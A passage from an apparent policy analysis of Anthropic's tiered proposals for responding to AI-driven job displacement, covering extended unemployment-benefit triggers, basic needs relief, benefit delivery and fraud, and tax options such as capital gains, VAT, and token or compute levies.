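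The look-back tests mean that unemployment must be rising as well as high. Suppose a state's unemployment rate has been 5% for years, jumps to 10% and stays there. If the state has adopted all the triggers based on the ordinary rate, this is what happens:

| | Rate now | One year earlier | Two years earlier | Rate needed for 20 weeks | Extra weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10% | 5% | 5% | 8% | 20 |
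| Year 2 | 10% | 10% | 5% | 8% | 20 |
| Year 3 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 11% | 0 |

In the third year, unemployment is still 10% but no longer above its earlier level, so the extension ends even though jobs are as scarce as before. The required trigger is not met either, because it also uses the two previous years for comparison. Someone laid off in year 3 would get 26 weeks of benefits, compared with up to 46 for someone laid off in year 1. After the 2008 crisis, Congress let states look back three years instead of two, but that option expired at the end of 2013 and would have delayed the cut-off by only a year.

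If unemployment rises slowly, a state can fail the test from the start. Suppose the rate climbs by a quarter of a point a year. When it reaches 6.5%, the rate two years earlier was 6.0%, and 110% of that is 6.6%, so the state misses the threshold. It also misses it every year afterwards, even if unemployment eventually reaches 10%. Gradual displacement by AI could raise unemployment in this way.

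Another flaw in the insured rate is that, since 1980, it has left out people on extended benefits, so it falls as claimants move from regular benefits to an extension. *Why Extended UI Benefits were Turned Off Prematurely* (2021), by Bell, Hedin and colleagues, reports that Minnesota's official insured rate fell to 4.80% in December 2020, just below the threshold, and the extension ended for about 25,300 people. The rate would have been 7.41% if it had included people on extensions. The same thing happened in 33 states and territories, where more than 300,000 people were drawing Extended Benefits when the program shut off. Some could move to an emergency program, but only because Congress had renewed it.

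When a state's extension ends, payments stop at once for everyone, including people who have just started to receive them.

### Making the extension automatic and uniform

Anthropic wants the government to consider a trigger that works automatically and uniformly across states. It cites *Unemployment Insurance and Macroeconomic Stabilization*, a 2019 proposal by Gabriel Chodorow-Reich of Harvard and John Coglianese of the Federal Reserve Board. The proposal would remove the look-back tests and add further automatic extensions when unemployment is extremely high. Under it, the federal government would pay the whole cost and raise weekly benefits during recessions.

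Federal funding would make uniformity across states realistic. States now pay half the cost of Extended Benefits from taxes on their employers, which gives them a reason to refuse the optional triggers. Before the pandemic, only 10 states had adopted the triggers based on the ordinary unemployment rate. Thirteen states added them while the federal government was paying the full cost, but wrote their laws so that the triggers would expire when full federal funding ended.

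The existing federal payroll tax, at most $42 per worker a year, could not cover the extended benefits. Even if employers paid the full $42 for all 170 million people in the labor force, the tax would raise about $7 billion, enough to give 1.2 million people 13 more weeks at the average benefit. In a sudden downturn, the government could borrow the rest, which Anthropic calls "textbook countercyclical policy". If high unemployment lasted for years, the government would need other revenue.

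A uniform trigger would still produce unequal benefits unless states also had to offer the same regular benefits. Federal law generally limits the standard extension to half of a worker's regular entitlement. Someone with 26 weeks of regular benefits gets 13 more, for a total of 39, while someone with 12 weeks gets six more, for a total of 18. Anthropic doesn't mention a minimum for regular benefits.

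On October 23, 2026, Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, released a draft bill with three colleagues. The U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) would require every state to pay benefits for at least 26 weeks and replace at least 75% of former pay, up to a maximum no lower than two-thirds of the state's average wage. In a state where the average is $1,200 a week, a worker earning that wage could get $800 a week. The bill would also make extensions fully federal and make their ending less abrupt. Blake (2026) reports in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* that benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5%, but that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled committee.

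That 8.5% shows a problem with Anthropic putting the reform in Tier 2. Current law already allows extensions at state unemployment rates of 6.5% and 8%, so waiting for about 10% would be weaker than current law in states that have adopted those triggers. Anthropic probably doesn't intend this, but it gives no threshold for the new trigger. It would be better to pass the reform now and set the trigger well below 10%.

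Automatic triggers may not improve on Congress's timing. Chodorow-Reich, Ganong and Gruber (2022), in *Should We Have Automatic Triggers for Unemployment Benefit Duration*, simulated workers' job histories week by week under different rules. Triggers designed to act at the start of a recession extended benefits in healthier labor markets than those in which Congress has usually acted. Congress's improvised extensions in the 2001 and 2007–2009 recessions compared favorably with common proposals for automatic ones.

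Workers can't plan around an extension that Congress may not pass. The Great Recession's emergency program lapsed five times before Congress renewed it. Congress is also used to acting in recessions, when falling output makes the emergency obvious. It might be slower to act if unemployment rose slowly while the economy was growing.

### Whether longer benefits keep people out of work

The usual objection to longer benefits is that people search less hard for work while receiving them. This is difficult to test because states extend benefits when jobs are already scarce, so in a simple comparison, the effects of a weak labor market would look like effects of the benefits.

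Chodorow-Reich, Coglianese and Karabarbounis (2019), whom Anthropic cites, avoided the problem by using errors in unemployment data. The triggers rely on early estimates of unemployment that statisticians later revise, so some states got longer benefits only because the first estimate was too high. Using only the differences in benefit length caused by these errors, they calculated that extending the maximum from 26 weeks to as many as 99 during the Great Recession raised the unemployment rate by at most 0.3 percentage points.

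Other economists have found much larger effects, which Anthropic doesn't mention. In a 2013 working paper, Marcus Hagedorn and colleagues compared neighboring counties across state borders and attributed most of the persistent rise in unemployment after 2008 to the extensions. They argued that longer benefits let workers hold out for higher pay, so firms create fewer jobs. Christopher Boone and colleagues (2021) also compared border counties but found no statistically significant effect. Their most precise estimates rule out a fall of more than 0.32 percentage points in the share of the population with a job.

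The most persuasive evidence that longer benefits discourage work comes from Missouri, which abruptly cut the maximum duration of benefits by 16 weeks in April 2011. Andrew Johnston and Alexandre Mas (2018) compared people who claimed just before and just after the change. Those who claimed after it returned to work about four weeks sooner, or a quarter of a week for each week of eligibility lost. The state's unemployment rate fell by almost one percentage point, with no sign that these workers took jobs from others. The comparison of individuals is strong, but the estimate for the whole labor market comes from a single state.

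Anthropic cites a 2021 paper by Peter Ganong and colleagues, who used bank account records to study the federal pandemic supplements of $600 and later $300 a week. The supplements had only a small effect on how quickly people found jobs. Anthropic uses this finding to support paying benefits for longer, although it concerns an increase in the weekly amount.

Kyle Coombs and colleagues (2022) provide a closer test because they studied what happened when many states ended the pandemic programs early, in June 2021, and cut off some people entirely. Among workers who had been on benefits that April, the cutoff reduced the share receiving benefits by 35 percentage points but raised the share with a job by only 4.4 points, so about one in eight of the people who lost their benefits found work as a result.

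These studies suggest that longer benefits delay some people's return to work, but usually not by much when jobs are scarce. By the Missouri estimate, 13 extra weeks of benefits would lengthen the average spell without work by about three weeks. People may use some of that time to find a better job. The delay would be harder to justify at 4% unemployment, when most people who search harder can find a job.

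### When the payments stop

Ganong and Noel (2019) used bank records to follow households' spending before and after unemployment benefits ran out. Households cut spending by about 6% when they lost a job and by a further 12% when benefits ended, even though they could foresee this months ahead. From this, they estimated that extending benefits does four times as much to steady people's spending as raising the weekly amount.

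This supports Anthropic's choice to make benefits last longer rather than pay more each week. Larger payments can also be expensive. During the pandemic, the weekly supplements cost $443.6 billion, while the extra weeks cost $85.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service. But the averages don't reflect workers such as the Mississippi claimant on $235 a week, who may fall behind on rent long before benefits run out.

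When UI benefits run out, other programs replace little of the lost income. Jesse Rothstein and Robert Valletta (2017) used a government survey to follow households after the 2001 and 2007–2009 recessions. Losing a job cut household income by about half, and UI made up just under half of the loss. A household that had $100,000 a year would fall to about $50,000 in other income plus $25,000 in UI at an annual rate. When UI ended, food stamps and other programs offset only a small part of the lost benefits, and the share of families in poverty nearly doubled.

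### Basic needs relief

Anthropic proposes to fill this gap with basic needs relief. In Tier 2, it would go to displaced workers who have exhausted their unemployment insurance and to new entrants who can document that they have searched for work for some time. The monthly payments are meant to keep food, housing and healthcare affordable. Anthropic leaves open whether to set up a new program or expand existing ones.

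It also doesn't specify the size of the payment, how long people could receive it, how long graduates must look for work before they qualify, or whether a spouse's or parents' income would count. The cost depends heavily on these choices. At 10% unemployment, about 17 million people would be out of work. If 3 in 10 of them received UI, about 12 million would not, although many of those would not qualify for relief. The table shows the annual cost at two payment levels. The higher one is close to today's average UI benefit.

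| Monthly payment | 3 million recipients | 12 million recipients |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $36 billion | $144 billion |
| $2,000 | $72 billion | $288 billion |

Counting household income would lower the cost and exclude graduates whose parents can easily support them. But it would slow applications, and a displaced worker whose spouse earned a modest wage might get nothing.

People who take jobs in fields with labor shortages would get a higher payment. Anthropic lists healthcare, education, child and elder care, infrastructure, ecosystem restoration and public safety. It doesn't explain whether these would be ordinary jobs with normal wages. If they were, the higher payment would amount to a wage subsidy, and a new care assistant could receive more than an experienced colleague. Employers could also respond by offering lower pay. If the payment replaced the wage, the government would get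 public services for less than the market rate, and existing staff would have reason to object. A training allowance followed by a normal wage would avoid both problems, and many of these jobs require training anyway.

### Delivering the money

In 2020, Congress gave every claimant the same $600 weekly supplement, largely because many state computer systems couldn't calculate a fixed percentage of each worker's wage. Someone who had earned $800 a week and qualified for $400 in regular benefits received $1,000, more than the job had paid.

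When two pandemic programs lapsed briefly in December 2020, Congress renewed them within days, but about 185,000 Californians could not claim benefits again until March, according to Bell and colleagues. An automatic trigger would prevent such a lapse only if the state's software could carry out the extension.

The agencies also paid out billions of dollars improperly, through honest mistakes as well as fraud. GAO reported in 2022 that estimated improper payments had risen from about $8 billion in fiscal year 2020 to $78 billion in 2021. In 2023 it estimated that fraud alone came to $100 billion to $135 billion over the pandemic, or 11–15% of all UI benefits. The new program for the self-employed was especially vulnerable because at first applicants could certify their own eligibility without documents.

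Stricter fraud checks can also do harm. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan wrongly accused about 40,000 people of fraud using an automated system. Anthropic wants modern systems that check identities in real time and compare claims across states. That is sensible as long as a person reviews each case before the state stops someone's payments.

Progress since then has been uneven. Congress provided $2 billion to modernize UI systems in 2021 and took back half of it in 2023. Wyden and his Republican counterpart, Mike Crapo, agreed in a statement from the Senate Finance Committee (2024) that the pandemic systems had been too slow and too vulnerable to fraud. They proposed a bill together, but Congress has done more to pursue old fraud than to prepare for new claims. Since March 2025, the House has passed two bills that would give prosecutors 10 years instead of five to charge pandemic fraud, and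 one of them would also cancel some of the money for administering UI. Unemployment has stayed low since the pandemic, so no surge in claims has tested the upgraded state systems.

Some state unemployment funds are also financially weak. In mid-2026, California still owed the federal government $18.7 billion it had borrowed to pay benefits. Its employers may face higher federal taxes until the state repays the loan, and a new wave of layoffs would add to the debt.

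All this work has to happen before a crisis. Anthropic includes it among the foundations it wants in any scenario, and it is probably the most urgent part of the company's UI proposals. Equitable Growth, a Washington research group, would also change the benefits themselves early. In its November plan, *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026), the group does not accept uncertainty about the pace of job loss as a reason to delay help that workers could use today. Its July brief called for longer benefits, higher replacement rates and easier eligibility, without tying these changes to 10% unemployment.

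### Graduates, freelancers and people whose occupation has shrunk

Unemployment insurance does not help graduates who never get a first job. Its funding gives firms some reason to avoid layoffs, because a firm's state tax rate rises when its former workers draw benefits, but a firm that stops recruiting pays nothing extra. Basic needs relief would help these graduates, though only once unemployment reached about 10%, and weak hiring of young people could last for years with unemployment at 5%.

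Anthropic's plan would not cover most freelancers until Tier 3, when it would extend relief to people who never qualified for UI. Freelancers usually have no UI to exhaust, and an experienced translator who has lost her clients is not a new entrant. Yet the evidence that AI replaces people is clearest in freelance work. The Wyden bill would cover freelancers sooner through a jobseeker's allowance for people outside regular UI, including gig workers, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026).

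Covering freelancers is feasible, since the pandemic program for people outside regular unemployment insurance paid out $131.8 billion. Deciding when a freelancer is unemployed is harder, because work can decline gradually and nobody dismisses them. The government could compare recent income with past tax returns, but people file those only once a year. A modest flat payment, checked later against their tax returns, would be quicker, and the government could recover money from people who had earned more than they reported.

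Workers whose occupation is shrinking may need to change occupations, which respondents in Anthropic's survey expected to take eight months, or about 35 weeks. Regular benefits would run out nine weeks too early, and a 13-week extension would cover the difference for a typical worker. But under the rules for Extended Benefits, a claimant loses the payments for refusing "any work within such individual's capabilities". A laid-off accountant could therefore have to accept a warehouse job, although Anthropic's stated reason for UI is to give people time to find a well-matched one.

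The Wyden bill tries to solve this with "transition wages" for people who retrain after technology has displaced them. Blake reports that they could get up to 26 more weeks of support, though Roll Call put the maximum at two years. To decide who qualifies, officials would have to determine whether technology or something else caused each job loss, a problem like the one they had under the old trade program. Offering the extra weeks to anyone in an approved course would avoid that investigation, but would also cover some people who lost their jobs for other reasons.

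Equitable Growth doubts that even a reformed UI system could handle a lasting restructuring, because it was built for individual job losses and ordinary recessions. Benefits based on a former wage make sense while the worker has a fair chance of earning a similar wage again. After several years without such jobs, these benefits would preserve old pay differences among people who were all out of work, so Anthropic would move toward a common floor in Tier 3.

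## Raising revenue when income shifts from wages to capital

Longer benefits and basic needs relief would cost the most when fewer people were earning wages to tax. According to *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), about three-quarters of federal revenue comes from taxes on labor. The government taxes capital more lightly. Anthropic therefore expects that if AI shifts income from workers to owners, tax revenue will shrink as a share of a growing economy while the cost of support rises.

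### Why revenue would lag behind income

Suppose national income is 100. Workers receive 60 and pay 30% of it in tax, while owners of capital receive 40 and pay 15%. The government collects 18 + 6 = 24. AI then raises national income to 150, but workers' income falls to 45 while capital owners' income rises to 105. At the same tax rates, the government now collects 13.5 + 15.75 = 29.25. Revenue has risen, but it has fallen from 24% to 19.5% of national income.

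A federal tax rate of 15% is a reasonable guess for income from AI. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) arrived at the same figure in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* New investments that only just cover their cost of funding face a federal tax rate of about 10%. Larger profits and returns on existing assets face the 21% corporate tax and then roughly 9% in capital gains tax, for a combined rate of 28% (1 − 0.79 × 0.91). If half of AI income comes from each source, the average rate is 19%, which they lowered to 15% to allow for evasion.

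The 30% tax rate on labor income is probably too high for federal taxes alone. Households paid an average federal rate of 20.6% in 2022. If capital income is 40% of the total and is taxed at 15%, labor income has to be taxed at about 24.3% to produce that average. With these rates, revenue in the example rises from 20.6 to 26.7 but falls as a share of income from 20.6% to 17.8%.

Taxing wages more heavily would not solve the problem for long. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most that a tax on wages could ever raise. If *s* is the labor share and *ε* measures how strongly people cut their work when take-home pay falls, then

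maximum revenue from taxing labor ÷ national output = *s* ÷ (1 + *εs*)

With *ε* at 0.5, taxes could raise up to 46% of output if the labor share were 60%, but only 26% if it were 30%, and that would require a tax rate of 87%. All US taxes, including state and local ones, now come to about 25% of output. If the labor share fell to 10%, taxes could raise less than 10% of output.

### Whether growth would supply the tax base

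In his essay for Anthropic, Amodei writes that "fast economic growth should create the tax base for shared prosperity." Revenue would probably rise, but whether it would rise enough depends on the cost of supporting displaced workers. The extreme scenario from Anthropic's economists provides a basis for estimating that cost. The table applies the federal rates above to that scenario's figures for the start of 2030, with labor taxed at 24.3% throughout.

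| | National income | To labor | To capital | Tax rate on capital | Revenue | Revenue as a share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 100 | 60 | 40 | 15% | 20.6 | 20.6% |
| Extreme scenario | 132.4 | 59.8 | 72.6 | 15% | 25.4 | 19.2% |
| Extreme scenario, capital taxed like labor | 132.4 | 59.8 | 72.6 | 24.3% | 32.2 | 24.3% |

At today's tax rates, growth would bring in extra revenue equal to 3.7% of the new GDP. That is about two-fifths of the 9% of GDP needed to replace cognitive workers' lost income, provided the government spent none of the extra money on anything else. Taxing capital at the same rate as labor would cover nearly all of that amount. This rough calculation ignores any investment the higher tax would discourage, but it suggests that growth could supply the tax base Amodei describes only if Congress also changed the rates.

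Dynan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for the next 30 years. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projects that federal debt will rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% over that time. In their most disruptive scenario, AI makes GDP 35% higher after three decades than it would otherwise be, and all the extra income goes to wealthy owners of capital. Debt is then 49 percentage points of GDP lower than in the CBO's projection. If the same people received the extra income partly as wages, debt would be 94 points lower. The shift from labor to capital therefore eliminates about half the debt reduction that growth would bring, even before any spending on displaced workers.

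Even the 49 points may be too optimistic. In a milder scenario, where AI raises everyone's income in proportion, debt falls by 39 points of GDP. Only about 2 of those points come from higher revenue relative to GDP, while 30 come from public spending growing more slowly than the economy. Social Security, for example, raises current retirees' pensions in line with prices rather than incomes. Dynan and colleagues point out that Congress has usually kept most kinds of spending roughly stable relative to GDP. If it did so again, much of the improvement would disappear.

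### Capital gains

A higher capital gains tax is one of Anthropic's candidates for raising revenue. Taxpayers report gains on their annual returns, and wealthy households would bear most of the increase because they own most of the shares. The top federal rate is now 23.8%, but owners owe nothing until they sell, and this delay lowers the effective rate. If shares grow by 7% a year for 30 years, paying 23.8% of the gain at the end costs the owner about as much as paying 12% of the growth every year.

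Owners who never sell can avoid capital gains tax. A founder whose shares have risen from $1 million to $101 million can buy a house by borrowing against them instead of selling. When the founder dies, the law resets the purchase price, for tax purposes, to the shares' value at death. Heirs who sell at once owe no capital gains tax on the $100 million, though the estate may owe a separate tax. Pension funds, retirement accounts, charities and most foreign investors generally pay no US capital gains tax when they sell, so a higher rate would not raise revenue from them.

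Economists disagree about how much income escapes tax. Dynan and colleagues cite an estimate that California's billionaires paid individual income tax equal to 0.2% of their wealth a year from 2023 to 2025. They also cite Zachary Liscow, who argues that existing taxes reach about 60% of the economic income of even the richest 0.1%, including gains on assets they have not sold. Both can be true because billionaires are a tiny part of the richest 0.1% and hold much more of their wealth in shares they never sell.

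A higher capital gains rate would encourage owners to wait even longer to sell, so it would raise less than a simple calculation suggests. It would also leave most of the gap between the tax rates on labor and capital in place. By Dynan and colleagues' method, doubling the effective capital gains rate from 9% to 18% would raise the overall tax rate on AI income only from 15% to about 18%, because ordinary returns on new equipment would still be lightly taxed. In the extreme scenario, the increase would raise about 1.5% of GDP, a sixth of the cost of the transfers.

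Ending the reset at death would make it much harder to avoid the tax by waiting to sell. Liscow favors this, along with higher top rates of income and corporate tax, partly because none of these changes requires the government to value unsold assets. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a left-leaning research group, would tax gains either as they build up or when they pass to heirs, according to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. Anthropic proposes only increasing the tax and does not mention the reset.

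### Tax consumption first and AI later

Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on consumption taxes for as long as people remain the main consumers. Most rich countries already have a value-added tax (VAT), which every business in a supply chain collects. With a 10% VAT, an AI company that sells $100 of services to a law firm charges the firm an extra $10 and pays it to the government. If the law firm uses those services to produce advice and sells it to a family for $500, it charges the family $50 in VAT, deducts the $10 it has already paid, and sends the government the remaining $40. The government receives $50 in total, all of it from the family's spending, and the tax adds nothing to the cost of using AI in production. Evasion is harder than with an ordinary sales tax, because the law firm needs the AI company's invoice to claim its deduction.

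Korinek and Lockwood argue against taxing capital income instead of consumption, partly because a tax on the returns from saving makes it more expensive to spend money later than to spend it now. People then save less, and the economy accumulates less capital. A constant consumption tax avoids this effect because it takes the same share whenever people spend. It also reaches people who live off their wealth. Korinek and Lockwood show that a consumption tax at rate *t* has the same effect as a tax of *t* ÷ (1 + *t*) on wages combined with a one-time levy at that rate on existing wealth. As wages shrink, more of the burden falls on existing wealth.

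The consumption tax would need a rate of about 37.5% to replace all current US taxes, equivalent to a 27% tax on wages and existing wealth. Raising 9% of GDP for the extreme scenario would take a rate of about 13.5% with no exemptions, since consumption is about two-thirds of income. The consumption tax is therefore the only one of Anthropic's candidates that could plausibly raise the full 9% alone.

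Consumption taxes fall most heavily on people who spend everything they earn. At a 13.5% rate, a family that spends its entire $40,000 income would pay $5,400, or 13.5% of income, while an executive who earns $1 million and spends a quarter of it would pay $33,750, or about 3%. Korinek and Lockwood deal with this by returning money to everyone in equal payments. Dynan and colleagues suggest leaving moderate amounts of consumption untaxed. Either approach would protect poorer households but require a higher rate to leave the same amount for displaced workers. Many retirees would still have reason to object, because they paid income tax on the money they saved and would be taxed again when they spent it. People can also avoid the tax by buying in the informal economy or doing more for themselves at home.

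The theory depends on strong assumptions, including that everyone can borrow and save freely and that differences in people's earning power never change. Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge that without these assumptions, replacing capital taxes with consumption taxes might leave some people worse off. They also cite Peter Diamond and Emmanuel Saez, who favor taxing capital income even in today's economy. If evasion or politics limited the consumption tax, Korinek and Lockwood would accept some tax on ordinary capital income.

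They would tax economic rent, one kind of capital income, heavily at any stage. Economic rent is a return above what the owner needed to make the investment worthwhile, such as the extra profit of a monopoly or the income from owning scarce land. Taxing it should not discourage useful investment. But a company's huge profits from AI may be the reward for a risky investment rather than rent. If investors expect the government to tax most of the gains and share none of the losses, they will make fewer risky investments.

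In Korinek and Lockwood's later stage, AI systems produce most of the output and also use a growing share of it. Their owners might already have everything they want and reinvest the rest in more data centers. A consumption tax would collect nothing from what they reinvest, so the government would have to tax the AI capital itself. The economists compare this to harvesting a growing tree, since taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest model, the best annual tax rate on the capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, or about 4%. With a different assumption about how people value present and future consumption, it is about 11%. These estimates are too far apart to set a tax rate, but the order of the two stages does not depend on them.

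Well before AI dominates the economy, the consumption tax could bring in revenue too late to support displaced workers. They need help at once, but owners who reinvest their profits may not spend them for decades. The government would collect the money eventually but would have to borrow in the meantime, which is a good argument for using some capital taxation earlier than the theory recommends.

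### Tokens, computing power and AI revenue

Members of Congress have mostly preferred to tax AI directly. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) describes progressives promoting such plans before the midterm elections. Several more plans followed over the summer. None of the proposals in the table appears to have become law.

| Sponsor | What it would tax | Use of the money |
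|---|---|---|
| Rep. Greg Casar | Large AI companies' tokens or revenue, at a rate that rises with unemployment | Jobs in care, education, construction and research |
| Sen. Bernie Sanders | The biggest AI companies, once, through a transfer of 50% of their stock | A sovereign wealth fund |
| Sen. Mark Kelly | Technology companies, partly through a charge on computing | An "AI Horizon Fund" for workers |
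| Sen. Ron Wyden (draft) | Data center operators' gross receipts | Not settled, with priority for people harmed by AI |
| Rep. Andrea Salinas | Data centers' electricity, at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Housing, public lands and infrastructure |

Casar's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) comes closest to Anthropic's idea of a levy on AI use. AI companies would pay the tax, and its rate would rise automatically with unemployment (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic warns that taxes tied to displacement are hard to administer. The bill avoids much of that difficulty by using the published unemployment rate, but the tax would also rise in an ordinary recession, and it might not rise at all if displaced workers stopped looking for jobs.

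Who bears a token tax depends on competition. If AI is far cheaper than a person, customers will keep buying it after a 10% tax, so the AI company can pass the tax on to them. The company has to absorb more of the tax if customers can switch to an untaxed alternative, such as an open-weight model, which its developer publishes for others to run. A customer that runs one on its own computers buys no tokens, and no AI company earns revenue from that use.

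Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) quotes Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the center-right American Action Forum, asking how anyone would identify a single token. Developers choose how their models divide text into tokens, so they could also reduce a per-token tax by making each token longer. A tax on the price of tokens avoids this problem. Kelly's bill has a different problem, according to tax columnist Leahey (2026), because it prices "computational processing" but defines a unit as 10 kilobytes of data. A 1,700-word legal memo takes up about 10 kilobytes, while a minute of ordinary online video can take up more than 30 megabytes, or over 3,000 units. If the tax applied to output, it would be far higher for the video, even though the memo may replace much more expensive human work.

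Korinek and Lockwood would limit token taxes to final consumers, just as a VAT lets businesses deduct the tax on what they buy. They argue that taxing businesses' use of AI would lead businesses to choose more expensive ways of producing the same thing. Exempting businesses would benefit AI companies with many business customers, and Korinek has since joined Anthropic, but the principle comes from a 1971 paper by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees. Korinek and Lockwood would also postpone most taxes on computing power until the later stage, because such taxes discourage investment in data centers.

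A government may instead want to discourage businesses from replacing people. The same tax cannot both slow displacement and raise revenue well, because the more workers firms keep in response, the less AI use remains to tax. Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of Brookings, whom Leddy cites, say lawmakers should first decide what they want to achieve. They expect a tax on AI to slow adoption without raising enough to solve the country's debt problem, and would rather reform capital taxes in general.

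Taxes on AI could pay for training and some longer benefits in the first two tiers, but probably not for replacing the income of a large part of the workforce. Giving 1 million displaced workers a short course and 26 more weeks of benefits would cost about $20 billion, which a 10% tax would raise from $200 billion of taxable AI sales. Salinas expects her electricity tax to bring in $1.76 billion a year, less than a tenth of the $20 billion. Transfers of 9% of GDP would cost about $2.7 trillion a year in a $30 trillion economy, and a 10% tax could raise that only if AI sales reached $27 trillion.

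Sanders's bill would take a large amount of wealth at once. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026) reports that the biggest AI companies would pay in stock, so they would not need to raise cash. In theory, an unexpected one-time tax on existing capital does little economic harm, because the investment has already happened. Korinek and Lockwood consider such a tax impractical because people may see it as expropriation, and a government that has imposed it once cannot easily promise not to repeat it. Investors would consider the risk of another such tax before funding the next AI company.

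### Company profits and the digital sector

Amodei also suggests taxing "relevant companies," without saying which ones or how. A higher corporate income tax rate would currently raise little from the leading AI developers. According to Ramzanali, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI do not pay federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. A higher rate would reach the established firms that sell them chips and computing power. Five of these firms (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia) received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025.

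Those firms might move abroad, however. In *Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI*, Benzell and Ye (2024) modeled a world of 17 regions in which automation speeds up tenfold and capital's share of US income rises from about 34% to 60% by 2060. They compared ways to fund a universal basic income of $5,000 a year for Americans. When the US alone raised its corporate tax, businesses left for other countries, the tax base shrank and every income group was worse off. With a progressive income tax or a VAT, the lowest-earning 76% of Americans gained substantially, while GDP was 2–3% lower in 2050.

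The simulation is a useful warning about acting alone, but it probably overstates the danger. Benzell and Ye give no figures for the corporate tax case and assume that capital-intensive businesses can move freely. Data centers need land and power, and companies want to stay near their engineers and customers. The government could reduce the incentive to leave by taxing profits according to where customers are. The tax scholar David Gamage proposed this in Anthropic's October 2025 list of ideas, along with treating a multinational and its subsidiaries as one company. A firm with half its sales in the US would then owe US tax on half its worldwide profit, even if it moved its headquarters to Ireland.

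Marinescu would tax the digital sector as a whole and use the money for a small cash benefit for everyone. In *Resilient by Design*, she presents this "digital dividend" as a program that could grow if jobs became scarce across the economy. The government could collect the tax as a percentage of subscription fees and other digital sales. Korinek and Lockwood think such a tax makes sense for services sold to consumers, who would probably pay much of it through higher prices. A 3% tax on $1 trillion of sales would raise $30 billion, or about $110 a year for each American adult, so the rate or the tax base would have to be much larger before the dividend could replace a wage.

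A digital sector is also hard to define when every large company uses software. A bank that built its own AI system might owe nothing, while a rival that bought the same service would pay the tax through a higher price. A VAT would treat the two banks more equally and would still collect money from AI companies' customers when they bought the final product.

### Deficits, inflation and when to legislate

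Anthropic accepts deficits in a sudden slump but wants permanent support to be funded by a permanent source of revenue. It warns that the US may enter a period of mass displacement with large deficits and recent inflation, which would leave little room to borrow. If inflation continued or a fiscal crisis occurred, Anthropic would prioritize measures that need no new public spending, such as changing regulations, moving money within existing budgets or requiring private insurance.

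These measures would be weak substitutes. Licensing reform can help some people find work, but it doesn't provide income to people who have none. A mandate for private insurance would keep the cost out of the government's budget, but if employers had to pay the premiums, hiring people would become more expensive and replacing them with AI more attractive. Moving money within the budget is more realistic for small programs than for transfers of 9% of GDP.

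High inflation would also make it harder to introduce a consumption tax, which would raise the most revenue of the candidate taxes. Businesses would probably pass most of a new 13.5% tax on to customers, raising prices by up to that amount. Unemployed people would immediately be able to buy less unless their benefits rose too. A capital gains tax would not raise prices in this way, but its revenue falls when share prices do. If an AI boom ended in a crash, the government could lose this revenue just as layoffs increased.

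Anthropic leaves all these taxes to Tier 3, but some would take years to set up. The US has no national VAT, so the government would have to register millions of businesses and teach them to use the system. Korinek and Lockwood would start strengthening consumption taxes now. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, notes that governments introduced the modern income tax and the VAT in response to major economic changes, sometimes belatedly. Congress could pass a VAT at a low rate in advance and raise it only if labor's share of income fell. Ending the reset of capital gains at death would be simpler because it needs no new tax system, and it would be worth doing even if AI displaced few workers.

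## Replacing lost income over the long term

New taxes would bring in money, but the government would still have to decide whom to pay and how much. For Tier 3, Anthropic proposes first enlarging the programs it recommends for milder disruption and then considering new ones, such as universal basic income (UBI) or a public fund that owns part of the AI industry. The new programs are hard to judge because every major trial of regular cash payments has taken place in an economy where recipients could also look for work.

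### From former pay to a common floor

Unemployment insurance would last longer as the labor market got worse, and wage insurance would have higher caps and last longer. Basic needs relief would also cover underemployed people and those who never qualified for unemployment insurance. Over time, Anthropic wants benefits to move toward a common level.

One reason for a common floor is fairness, since old pay differences are hard to justify among people who have all been out of work for years. Another is cost. Paying 10 million people who used to earn $150,000 the maximum Massachusetts benefit for a year would cost about $547 billion, compared with $240 billion if each received $2,000 a month. Anthropic also sees a common floor as a natural step toward a universal payment.

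The company names no amount for the floor. The table assumes $2,000 a month and treats UI as if it lasted the whole year.

| Annual income while out of work | Former $40,000 earner | Former $150,000 earner |
|---|---|---|
| UI in Massachusetts | $20,000 (50% of former pay) | $54,700 (36%) |
| UI in Mississippi | $12,200 (31%) | $12,200 (8%) |
| Common floor of $2,000 a month | $24,000 (60%) | $24,000 (16%) |

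In Massachusetts, the floor would give the low earner $4,000 a year more and the high earner $30,700 less. In Mississippi, both would gain about $11,800 a year, because the maximum benefit there is so low that both already receive it. A national floor would therefore shift money between states as well as between workers.

The federal UI tax is at most $42 a year for either worker, so the high earner's job did not fund a bigger federal extension. That weakens the objection that UI is insurance and should reflect what a worker has lost. A better objection is that people can't quickly get out of a mortgage they took on with a $150,000 salary, so the government could lower the benefit in stages, for example to $39,300 after a year and to the floor after two.

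It also has to decide what happens when someone on the floor finds a little work. Suppose a person who receives $2,000 a month takes a part-time job that pays $1,200. If the government reduces the payment by a dollar for every dollar earned, the person's income stays at $2,000 and the work brings in nothing. If it reduces the payment by 50 cents per dollar, the person gets $1,400 plus the wage, or $2,600. In general, with a floor *G*, earnings *E* and a withdrawal rate *t*,

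payment = *G* − *t* × *E*, until it reaches zero at *E* = *G* ÷ *t*

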